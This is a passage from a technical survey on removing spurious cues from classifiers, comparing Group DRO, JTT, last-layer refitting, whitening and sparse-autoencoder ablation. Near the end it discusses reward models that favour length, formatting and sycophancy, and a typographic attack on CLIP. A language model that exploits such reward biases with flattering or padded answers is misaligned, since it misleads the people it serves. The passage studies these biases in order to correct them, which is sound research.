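$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; (x,y))}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y)).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example, the two $\eta$s are step sizes, and the algorithm rescales the group weights to sum to one before using them in the second update. A group with high losses gains weight exponentially. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.1 and 0.1, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. After 500 updates to each, the first group has $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of the second.

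Group DRO achieves little with default settings, because a large network can fit every training example. Training loss is then close to zero for every group, so weighting the worst group more heavily makes almost no difference. On CelebA, Group DRO had 41.1% worst-group test accuracy, the same as ordinary training.

The remedy is to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. The same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 37.8%, since a network that can't fit every example minimises its average loss by fitting the common groups rather than the rare ones. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%.

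Classifiers also generalise worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tune. This term is almost eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

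A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. This worked nearly as well on Waterbirds (88.0%) and less well on CelebA (83.3%), but reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ordinary training. Apparently the fixed weights made the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others, whereas Group DRO reduces a group's weight once its loss is low.

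Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also needs group labels on the validation data, because the penalty, the stopping time and $C$ must all be tuned for the worst group.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need group labels for the training set. It trains a first model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the full set, with each misclassified example repeated many times.

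JTT depends on how long the first model trains. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. A model that trains for too long memorises the exceptions and makes almost no errors on the training set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that methods of this kind therefore can't repair a finished model without access to its training process.

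The misclassified examples include both exceptions to the spurious correlation and examples that follow it. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply that about 19% were waterbirds on land and 27% were landbirds on water, which are the exceptions. More than half were waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Exceptions therefore made up less than half of the misclassified examples, compared with 72% for the idealised first model in the opening section.

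Liu and colleagues suspect that the misclassified images include waterbirds on water because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Repeating these waterbird images also helps. Without them, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of its benefit comes from correcting class imbalance. Accuracy was still 86% when Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, so the choice of images within a group hardly matters.

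On MultiNLI, the first model's errors do little to identify the worst group, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word. These pairs made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the errors. JTT still raised accuracy on them from 67.9% with ordinary training to 72.6%.

JTT uses no group labels to fit either model, but choosing its settings does require them:

| Worst-group accuracy of JTT (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
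|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Settings chosen by average validation accuracy | 62.5 | 40.6 |

JTT tuned without validation group labels did worse than ordinary training tuned with them, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The labelled validation set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual set (119 images) worked as well as the whole set, but accuracy fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

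### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and fit a logistic regression in its place. They fit it on held-out data with the same number of examples from every group, keeping all of the smallest group and drawing random samples of the same size from the others. They then average the weights over ten such draws. An L1 penalty can set the weights on unneeded features to zero.

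Refitting on balanced training data worked considerably worse than refitting on held-out data. The network has probably already memorised the training exceptions, so their activations look easier to classify than those of new exceptions. DFR therefore needs group labels only on the validation set, which it uses to fit the last layer and choose the penalty. The oracle in the SHIFT experiment was essentially DFR on top of a fixed language model.

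Refitting the last layer can only work if the network still encodes the task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images in which bird and background match | Ordinary test images (%) | Grey background (%) |
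|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

The network trained only on images whose background matched the bird did very badly on ordinary images, but it recognised birds almost perfectly when the misleading background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. A new last layer can therefore reduce the background score and keep the bird score.

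These networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they were trained on Waterbirds, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the cue. The task was to classify the bottom image as a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

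When the top image always matched the label, the networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. A logistic regression fitted to their activations on balanced data still recovered the task for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks, where the task was much harder than the cue. When the top image matched in 99% of the training data, the regression recovered all three tasks almost perfectly. A few exceptions in training were enough for the networks to learn the harder feature, even though their last layers didn't use it properly.

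If a network already encodes the task after ordinary training, Group DRO's advantage may come mostly from its last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained ordinarily and with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After the last layers were refitted on the same balanced data, accuracy was 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across all the image and text datasets they studied, specialised training added no more than one or two points after refitting.

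However, retraining only the last layer corrects a bias toward texture much less than training the whole network does. Image classifiers often rely on an object's texture more than its shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with the original textures removed. When they tested it on images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, the share it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the images with textures removed gives 81.4%. Refitting also reduced accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

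### The benchmark scores, old and new

Kirichenko and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies, in percent, for the main methods. The balanced-subset row gives results for ordinary training on a random subset of the data with equal group sizes.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
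| Balanced subset | Every example | For tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| JTT | None | For tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | Every example | For tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| DFR | None | For fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

These scores are from 2022 or earlier and no longer show what a good classifier can achieve. They all come from two networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by applying DFR to ConvNeXt, a newer image network, after ordinary training. The gain on Waterbirds from using the newer network is larger than the gap between Group DRO and DFR in the table.

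The baseline also varies between papers. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 68.8% for Izmailov and colleagues, 72.6% for Liu and colleagues and 74.9% here. Small differences between methods tested in different papers therefore mean little.

In 2026, Holstege and colleagues still counted DFR among the state-of-the-art last-layer methods and still used ResNet-50 and BERT for their main tests. They also reported much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model, and attributed this to general improvements in the model. But their Waterbirds validation set, which has 13 waterbirds on land, contains far fewer exceptions than those used in earlier work. DFR therefore has to fit its last layer to at most 52 images at a time, so its Waterbirds results don't show whether the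 method has improved or declined since 2022.

Some newer methods use no group labels even for validation. Le and colleagues cluster the activations just before a trained network's last layer, assuming that images with the same cue lie close together. They then freeze the network's weights and learn which ones to delete, using a loss that brings images of the same class together and breaks up the clusters. In their tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of skin-cancer images, their method had higher worst-group accuracy than every other method without group labels and was competitive with methods that used them.

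### Why a probe prefers high-variance directions

Whitening also avoids group labels, but it requires much less work than pruning a network. The first section traced part of a probe's preference for the cue to the penalty on large weights. The same preference appears without a penalty. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the direction of the *max-margin classifier*, the solution of

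$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i,$$

where each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Among all the weight vectors that classify every example with a margin of at least one, this picks the shortest. A feature with a large scale is therefore cheap to use here too.

The cue gets the exceptions in the training data wrong, but the constraint still doesn't rule it out. Holstege and colleagues show why with artificial data. Each of 1,000 examples has a core feature near $+1$ or $-1$ that follows the task, and a cue feature near $+5$ or $-5$ that agrees with the task 90% of the time. Each example also has many coordinates of pure noise, whose squares add up to about 400.

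We can roughly estimate the squared norm $\lVert w \rVert^2$ that each strategy requires by ignoring the small variation in the two features. A probe that uses the core feature needs a weight of 1, so $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 1. A probe that uses the cue needs a weight of 0.2, so $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 0.04, but it gives every exception a score of $-1$ where $+1$ is required. It can correct an exception by memorising that example's noise. If the noise vectors barely overlap, moving a score by 2 along a vector of squared length 400 adds $2^2/400 = 0.01$ to $\lVert w \rVert^2$.

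With ten exceptions, using the cue and memorising the exceptions carries a penalty of 0.14, far less than using the core feature. With 100 exceptions, as in these data, the penalty is 1.04, about the same as for the core feature. A probe can therefore fit every exception in its training set and still fail on new ones, and the penalty for doing so shrinks as the number of exceptions falls.

### What whitening changes

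Whitening removes the cue's discount by rotating the activations onto uncorrelated directions and dividing each by its standard deviation. To show where this leads, Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem about their artificial data. They let the number of examples and the number of noise coordinates grow together, with more coordinates than examples and equally many examples of each class. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the core feature and in the cue before its scale is enlarged, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between cue and task. With $\zeta = 1 + \sigma^2$, the whitened max-margin classifier's weights approach

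$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{cue}} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}.$$

The second weight is the one for the cue after rescaling it to the size of the core feature. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, which means 90% agreement, $\zeta$ is 1.01 and the weights are

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1.01 - 0.64}{1.0201 - 0.64} \approx 0.97, \qquad w_{\text{cue}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{1.0201 - 0.64} \approx 0.02.$$

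The cue's original scale appears nowhere in these formulas, so making it larger no longer gives it any influence.

The limits are also the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the label on the two features. Whitening therefore does not distinguish spurious features from core ones. The core feature gets the larger weight here because it predicts the label more accurately than the cue. With the noise level from the previous section's worked example ($\sigma^2 = 0.25$), the weights would be about 0.66 for the core feature and 0.22 for the cue. These are the weights of the least-squares classifier in that example, which got fewer of the exceptions right than the core feature alone would have.

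On real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the last-layer activations of fine-tuned networks. They chose the penalty by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, so they never needed group labels. Besides its 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds, whitening significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Results were similar with a newer image network and with DeBERTa-v3.

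Standardisation, a common step that rescales each coordinate separately, is not a substitute for whitening. It leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, so some directions still have much more variance than others. On Waterbirds it did 23.6 points worse than whitening and about ten points worse than no preprocessing.

Holstege and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the average variance along each probe's weight vector. On all three datasets, ordinary probes lay close to the directions of highest variance, while whitened probes relied on directions with much less variance. On MultiNLI, however, the whitened probe did no better on the worst group. Lower variance therefore doesn't guarantee a less spurious feature, and if the task feature lies along the high-variance direction, whitening could make the probe worse.

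Whitening can also amplify noise. When there are about as many examples as dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviation greatly magnifies the values along them. Whitening with the raw sample covariance did poorly in this case on the artificial data. Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate that adjusts the variances before whitening, but it made no significant difference on the real datasets.

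### Adding whitening to other methods

Holstege and colleagues also combined whitening with DFR and two other last-layer methods. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces DFR's balanced sample with weights based on the original network's confidence. If the network gives held-out example $i$ a probability $p_i$ of having its correct label, and $n_{y_i}$ examples share that label, the example's weight is proportional to

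$$\frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}}.$$

With $\gamma = 4$, an example that the network gets badly wrong ($p = 0.05$) counts about 37 times as much as an example of the same class that it gets right with confidence ($p = 0.95$). A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. AFR needs group labels only for the part of the validation data used to choose $\gamma$ and the penalty.

NeuronTune needs no group labels. For each class, it compares the typical size of each activation coordinate on misclassified and correctly classified examples. It removes the coordinates that are larger on the misclassified examples and fits a new last layer to the rest. Like SHIFT, it deletes parts of the representation, but it selects them by their link with errors instead of by what they mean to a person. Holstege and colleagues simplified both methods, for instance by running NeuronTune's selection step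 once instead of repeatedly, so their results may differ from those of the originals.

| Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy, compared with no preprocessing | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | +13.5 points | Significant gain | Not significant |
| DFR | Gain | Not significant | Not significant |
| AFR | Gain | Not significant | Not significant |
| NeuronTune | No clear gain | Not significant | −0.8 points |

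Holstege and colleagues say the gains are missing because these methods already move the classifier away from high-variance directions in most cases. Whitening helped DFR most clearly on Waterbirds, where it also reduced DFR's reliance on such directions the most. But on CelebA, adding whitening to AFR lowered the average accuracy over the four groups by 0.8 points.

### How many exceptions are enough

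The theorem on whitening can also show what happens as exceptions disappear. It covers only correlations strictly between 0 and 1, so the last row below is an extrapolation that puts $\rho = 1$ into the formulas of Holstege and colleagues, not a result of theirs. The noise is 0.1 in every row.

| Correlation | Cue and task agree | Core weight | Rescaled cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
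| 0.9 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 (extrapolated) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 1 the two weights are equal, so a new exception scores zero on average and the probe gets it right half the time. With the raw probe, ignoring the noise, a cue with five times the scale of the core feature would have 25 times its influence, and the probe would get almost every exception wrong. Whitening is therefore an improvement, but it can't favour the core feature over a cue that predicts the training labels equally well.

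DFR can repair a network trained on such data, as the experiments with stacked images show, but only because its balanced sample includes examples where the cue and the task label disagree, which the training set lacks. It therefore needs these examples in the validation set instead of the training set, much as LEACE needs cue labels on data where the cue does not always match the task label.

A small number of balanced examples can be enough. In the scores that Kirichenko and colleagues collected, ordinary training on the balanced subset of Waterbirds, which contains 224 images, 56 from each group, reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy. This is probably an unusually easy case because the network had already learned a great deal about photographs of birds. The balanced subset of MultiNLI has over 9,000 sentence pairs, but training on it reached only 68.9%, almost nine points below Group DRO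 on the full data.

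## Tests of several methods on the same task

A small balanced sample can be enough to repair a classifier, so an SAE method that uses cue labels has to be compared with a simpler method that uses the same labels. Few experiments include this comparison. The closest ones ablate SAE latents, or remove similar sparse features, in image models and in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training.

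### Choosing CLIP latents by their cue labels

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into vectors and places matching pairs close together. It can classify images without training on the task. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. Any reliance on the background therefore comes from CLIP's general training, and there is no classifier head to refit.

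Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each of CLIP's 12 layers. They then split the training images by whether the cue $A$ was present, and selected latent $i$ if its average strength was higher with the cue by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i(x) \mid A] > \mathbb{E}[f_i(x) \mid \text{not } A] + \tau.$$

They zeroed the selected latents in one layer, let the later layers run on the altered activations, and repeated this for every layer. They chose $\tau$ on validation data in two ways. The *strict* setting maximised both overall and worst-group accuracy. The *relaxed* setting prioritised worst-group accuracy and let accuracy on the other groups drop by up to 4%.

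The method doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents, but it needs cue labels for the training images and both cue and task labels for the validation images. A user with those labels could also refit the last layer on a balanced sample, or run Group DRO if the training images have task labels too. Joseph and colleagues did not test either alternative.

This selection rule is closely related to linear erasure. If we write each activation as its SAE reconstruction plus the error, the difference between the average activations with and without the cue is

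$$\Delta \bar x = \sum_i \Delta \bar f_i \, v_i + \Delta \bar\epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ marks a difference between the two averages. The left side is the direction that LEACE removes for a cue with two values, up to scale. The rule picks the latents with the largest positive terms in the sum. The SAE therefore adds no information about which inputs contain the cue. It offers a way to remove part of the difference, and to do so only in inputs where the selected latents are active.

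The table gives test accuracy in percent for the layer and SAE with the best worst-group result. As a control, Joseph and colleagues applied the same selection rule to CLIP's own neurons. In their CelebA task, gender is the label and blond hair is the cue, the reverse of the usual setup, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the previous section.

| | CelebA: overall | CelebA: worst group | Waterbirds: overall | Waterbirds: worst group |
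|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| Neurons, strict | 92.8 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| SAE latents, strict | 93.6 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 24.6 |
| Neurons, relaxed | 93.5 | 80.6 | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| SAE latents, relaxed | 94.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 36.6 |

SAE latents did better than neurons on both datasets, and ablating random latents changed worst-group accuracy by at most about one point. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) also found that SAEs allow more selective removal of a concept than a model's own units, though not on a task with a spurious cue.

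The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. All the CelebA worst-group figures are multiples of 1/180, so that group evidently has 180 images, and the strict setting corrected six of them. The relaxed setting corrected 16, but that was the best result on the test images among 58 combinations of layer and SAE. For Waterbirds, the main results list the 24.6% worst-group accuracy with an overall accuracy of 72.0%, but the 72.0% came from a different SAE at the same layer. That SAE lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%.

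Even in the best Waterbirds result, the classifier misclassified almost two thirds of the worst group. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue, such as a background, gets mixed with other features early in the network, while a localised cue, such as blond hair, stays separable until later. This would explain why the best layers were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds and 7 to 9 for CelebA.

The selection rule may also contribute to the problem. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water backgrounds are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land backgrounds. A latent that responds only to waterbirds, whatever the background, would therefore show a difference between backgrounds 84% as large as that of an equally strong latent that responds only to water. A threshold can hardly separate the two, so ablation may remove the task signal as well. In CelebA, the corresponding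 figure for a latent that responds only to women is about 42%.

If the researchers applied the rule exactly as they state it, it also selected only latents that activate more strongly on water backgrounds. The worst group is presumably waterbirds on land, where those latents should already be mostly inactive. Removing them therefore can't do much for that group, whereas removing blond-hair latents can help blond men.

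### Removing written words from CLIP's view

Joseph and colleagues also tested their method on a cue that they could add to any image. CLIP is vulnerable to *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture, such as "tiger" on a photo of something else. The researchers added words to ImageNet photographs and selected the last-layer latents that activated more strongly with the words than without them. They also included latents with similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary.

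Here each photograph appears both with and without the cue, so both sets contain the same objects and the selection rule is much less likely to pick up the task. The alternative, Defense-Prefix, trains an extra token to put before the class name. It changes only the text side of CLIP, so it can be combined with the ablation.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
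|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE ablation | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance. SAE ablation alone scores one point higher than the competing method on one test set and lower on the other two, but combining the two methods does at least as well as either one on all three. The ablation lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points. This comparison is better evidence for SAE ablation than the Waterbirds result, because the competing method is strong and was designed for the same problem.

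### SpLiCE and a dictionary of words

A year earlier, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, had obtained readable features from CLIP without training an SAE. Because CLIP puts text and images in the same space, the vector for a word can serve as a dictionary direction. They took 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, and put their vectors in the columns of a matrix $C$. For an image vector $z$, SpLiCE finds concept weights $c$ by solving

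$$\min_{c \,\ge\, 0} \; \lVert C c - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert c \rVert_1.$$

SpLiCE trades off reconstruction against sparsity, as an SAE does, but its directions are fixed in advance and each has a name. It first subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average concept vector from the words, because CLIP's image and text vectors otherwise lie in separate regions. It usually lists 5 to 20 concepts per image.

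For Waterbirds, Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear probe on the concept weights. They then removed the concepts "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". The probe's accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for waterbirds on land and fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for landbirds on land.

As in SHIFT, a person chose what to remove based on its meaning, so the edit itself needed no cue labels. The word list also contained a strong hint about the cue. "Bamboo" had the largest weight of any concept in the landbird training images, 28 times its weight in the waterbird training images. In the more balanced validation images, its weight was almost the same for both groups.

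However, Bhalla and colleagues reported only the two groups with land backgrounds. They removed no water concepts, so the probe may still misclassify landbirds on water, and the worst-group accuracy after the edit may be below 0.60. They also didn't compare the edit with any other way of removing the background, such as projecting the vector for "forest" out of CLIP's image vectors, which needs no sparse decomposition.

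Their other test, on CelebA, measured how completely an edit removes a concept and how much else it damages. After they deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from the concept weights, probe accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender.

SpLiCE improved its weaker group by 12 points and Joseph and colleagues' SAEs improved theirs by 14. These gains aren't directly comparable, because SpLiCE started from a trained probe at 48% and the SAEs from an untrained classifier at 22%. SpLiCE takes much less compute because it needs no SAE, but it can only express cues that its vocabulary has words for, which might exclude a scanner artefact or a slight colour shift.

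### A formatting cue in reward models

If a reward model gives higher scores to longer or neatly formatted answers, a language model trained on those scores learns to produce such answers even when they are wrong. Length and formatting are therefore spurious cues, although a reader may reasonably prefer some formatting.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the preference for Markdown, the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold text. A language model wrote 500 formatted answers and then stripped the markup from each without changing the words. Like the photographs with added text, these pairs differ only in the cue, and they provide disambiguating data without hand labelling.

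For each SAE latent, the researchers calculated how much stronger it was on the formatted answer, averaged over the pairs. They divided this by a measure of how much the difference varied between pairs, so a latent scored highly only if it responded consistently. They selected the ten highest-scoring latents from the first ten layers and set them to zero. The later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction, so this edit also removes the SAE error, whereas SHIFT keeps it.

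The researchers used public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of the six reward models, rather than training their own. These SAEs reconstructed the reward models' activations poorly beyond the first ten layers.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues took the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer and subtracted it from every activation. They tested both methods on RM-Bench, where the reward model must prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in the Easy comparisons, equal formatting in the Normal ones, and worse formatting in the Hard ones. The table shows accuracies averaged over the six models.

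| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |
| Ten SAE latents zeroed | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

The SAE edit raises the score on the Hard comparisons by 7.3 points and lowers it on the Normal ones by only one point. A lower score on the Easy comparisons is expected, because formatting helped the original models get some of those right. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrinks only from 42 to 30 points, so most of the dependence on style remains, and it may come from aspects of style other than Markdown.

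Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse decomposition is a prerequisite for removing the bias, since the alternative brought overall accuracy close to chance. The alternative, however, is not a reasonable way to erase a cue. Subtracting the same vector $d$ from every activation leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged:

$$(x_1 - d) - (x_2 - d) = x_1 - x_2.$$

If a linear head were applied directly to these activations, every score would change by the same amount and the ranking of the answers would stay the same. The subtraction affects the ranking only because the later layers are nonlinear and now receive activations unlike those they were trained on. The residual stream also carries each subtraction forward to the next layer, where the method subtracts again, so the total shift is probably far too large. On two of the six models, accuracy was about 20% on Easy comparisons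 and 81% on Hard ones, so the edited models had a strong tendency to score *plain* answers higher.

A fair alternative would be to project out each activation's component along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, or to fit LEACE to the same 500 pairs. LEACE should do little damage here because the two answers in a pair have the same content, so this difference should contain little about answer quality.

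The latents also need to be chosen for the particular model. When Sun and colleagues zeroed the ten latents chosen for a different reward model in Tulu, Tulu's Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Zeroing latents chosen for Tulu itself left its accuracy at 73.6%.

### A latent's own direction against the covariance direction

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. It edits only the reward model's final linear head, $w$, and works with seven attributes chosen in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. It trains a sparse encoder and decoder, much like a TopK SAE, on the difference between the activations of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, labels tie one latent to each attribute. The latent for length, for example, must track differences in word count and respond in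 the right direction when a rewrite makes an answer longer or shorter.

The supervision raised the average correlation between latents and attributes on held-out data from 0.26 to 0.55. The lower figure is for an ordinary SAE trained on the same pairs, using the latent most correlated with each attribute.

The head can then be edited along some direction $u$:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u.$$

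At $\lambda = 1$, moving the activation along $u$ does not change the new head's reward. One choice for $u$ is the latent's decoder direction, $v_a$. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction then has no effect on the reward, as if the latent had been ablated. The other choice is the covariance between the activation and the latent's strength, $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(x, f_a)$. The reward then has zero covariance with the latent, which is the condition that LEACE imposes for a cue label. LEACE would subtract a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1} C_a$ from the head instead of a multiple of $C_a$, because that meets the condition with the smallest change to the rewards.

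Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each attribute, limiting how much accuracy the edited model may lose on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, they use the answers and their original scores to choose which attribute to correct, without knowing which answers people preferred. They also compare their edits with retraining the reward model, either with RRM, an existing robust training procedure, or by fine-tuning on rewritten answers.

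| Average gain over five reward models (points) | RM-Bench, Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction, one attribute | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance direction, one attribute | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| Covariance directions, several attributes | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| Retraining with RRM | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

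The same latent detects the attribute in the first two rows, but editing along its own direction achieves almost nothing. The formula for $\Delta \bar x$ suggests that this is because an attribute such as length shifts the activation along the directions of many latents. The covariance direction includes all of these directions, while $v_a$ is only one of them. A latent that detects an attribute well can therefore still be a poor choice for removing it.

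SHIFT may still work despite this, because it ablates dozens of latents and can cover much more of the shift. The dictionary is also unusual, since the supervision acts on the latents' strengths and may leave their decoder directions less meaningful than an ordinary SAE's.

The benchmarks mostly contain cases in which style and quality conflict, so an edit that makes the reward model penalize good formatting would also score well. Sun and colleagues' subtraction had this effect when it reached 81% on the Hard comparisons. The limit on lost accuracy makes such a reversal less likely, but separate results for the Easy comparisons would be more convincing. Retraining with RRM beat the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models.

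Liu and colleagues also tested their covariance edits with a version of the flattery test that SHIFT's critics had proposed. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the original and the edited version of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. The edit lowered the sycophancy rating from 0.08 to 0.04 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama. Average answer length fell from 331 to 285 words for Qwen and from 318 to 291 for Llama. Quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for Qwen and hardly changed for Llama.

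This test shows that removing a known cue from a reward model can improve the models trained with that reward model. Because the researchers had named the attributes beforehand, it does not show that a person could have discovered the cue in a list of latents.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), whose method edits neurons, includes two much simpler baselines for length. One subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character, and the other estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts that. Neither requires access to the activations, so any SAE method for length should have to beat them.

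### An experiment with equal access to labels

None of these studies gives SAE ablation, linear erasure and group-robust training the same labels on the same task:

| Study | What the researchers used to choose the edit | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Cue labels for training, group labels for validation | Neurons, random latents; Defense-Prefix for written words |
| Bhalla and colleagues | A person's choice of words | None for the Waterbirds edit |
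| Sun and colleagues | 500 matched pairs | Subtracting a fixed vector |
| Liu and colleagues | Attribute measurements, rewrites and preference labels | Covariance direction, two kinds of retraining |

Comparisons between model editing and group-robust training exist for image classifiers. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than competing methods, both those that use group annotations and those that don't, but its method changes one weight of the network and doesn't use an SAE.

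An experiment covering all the families of methods could use the biographies and Gemma-2-2B. It should include professors and nurses as well as a harder pair, such as surgeons and physicians. The cue and the task label would agree in 90%, 99% or 100% of the training data. Separately, each method would receive group labels for 0, 20, 100 or 500 biographies, and any labelled set would include all four groups. Every label used would count towards this total, including those used to choose a layer, a threshold or a penalty.

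Without group labels, the test would compare an ordinary probe, whitening, word deletion, concept bottleneck probing and SHIFT. The people judging the latents for SHIFT shouldn't know the cue in advance, and the experimenters should record how long the judging takes. With some group labels, the test would also include LEACE, TC-LEACE, DFR, Group DRO applied to the probe, and removing latents chosen by their difference in mean strength. SHIFT should also be allowed to use the labels, for instance to decide how many latents to remove.

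Every representation edit would need results with and without refitting the head, because refitting made a large difference to SHIFT on Gemma. Two controls would isolate what the SAE contributes. One would ablate randomly chosen *influential* latents, to test the judges' choices. The other would project out the difference between the average activations with and without the cue, using the same labels that were used to choose latents by mean strength.

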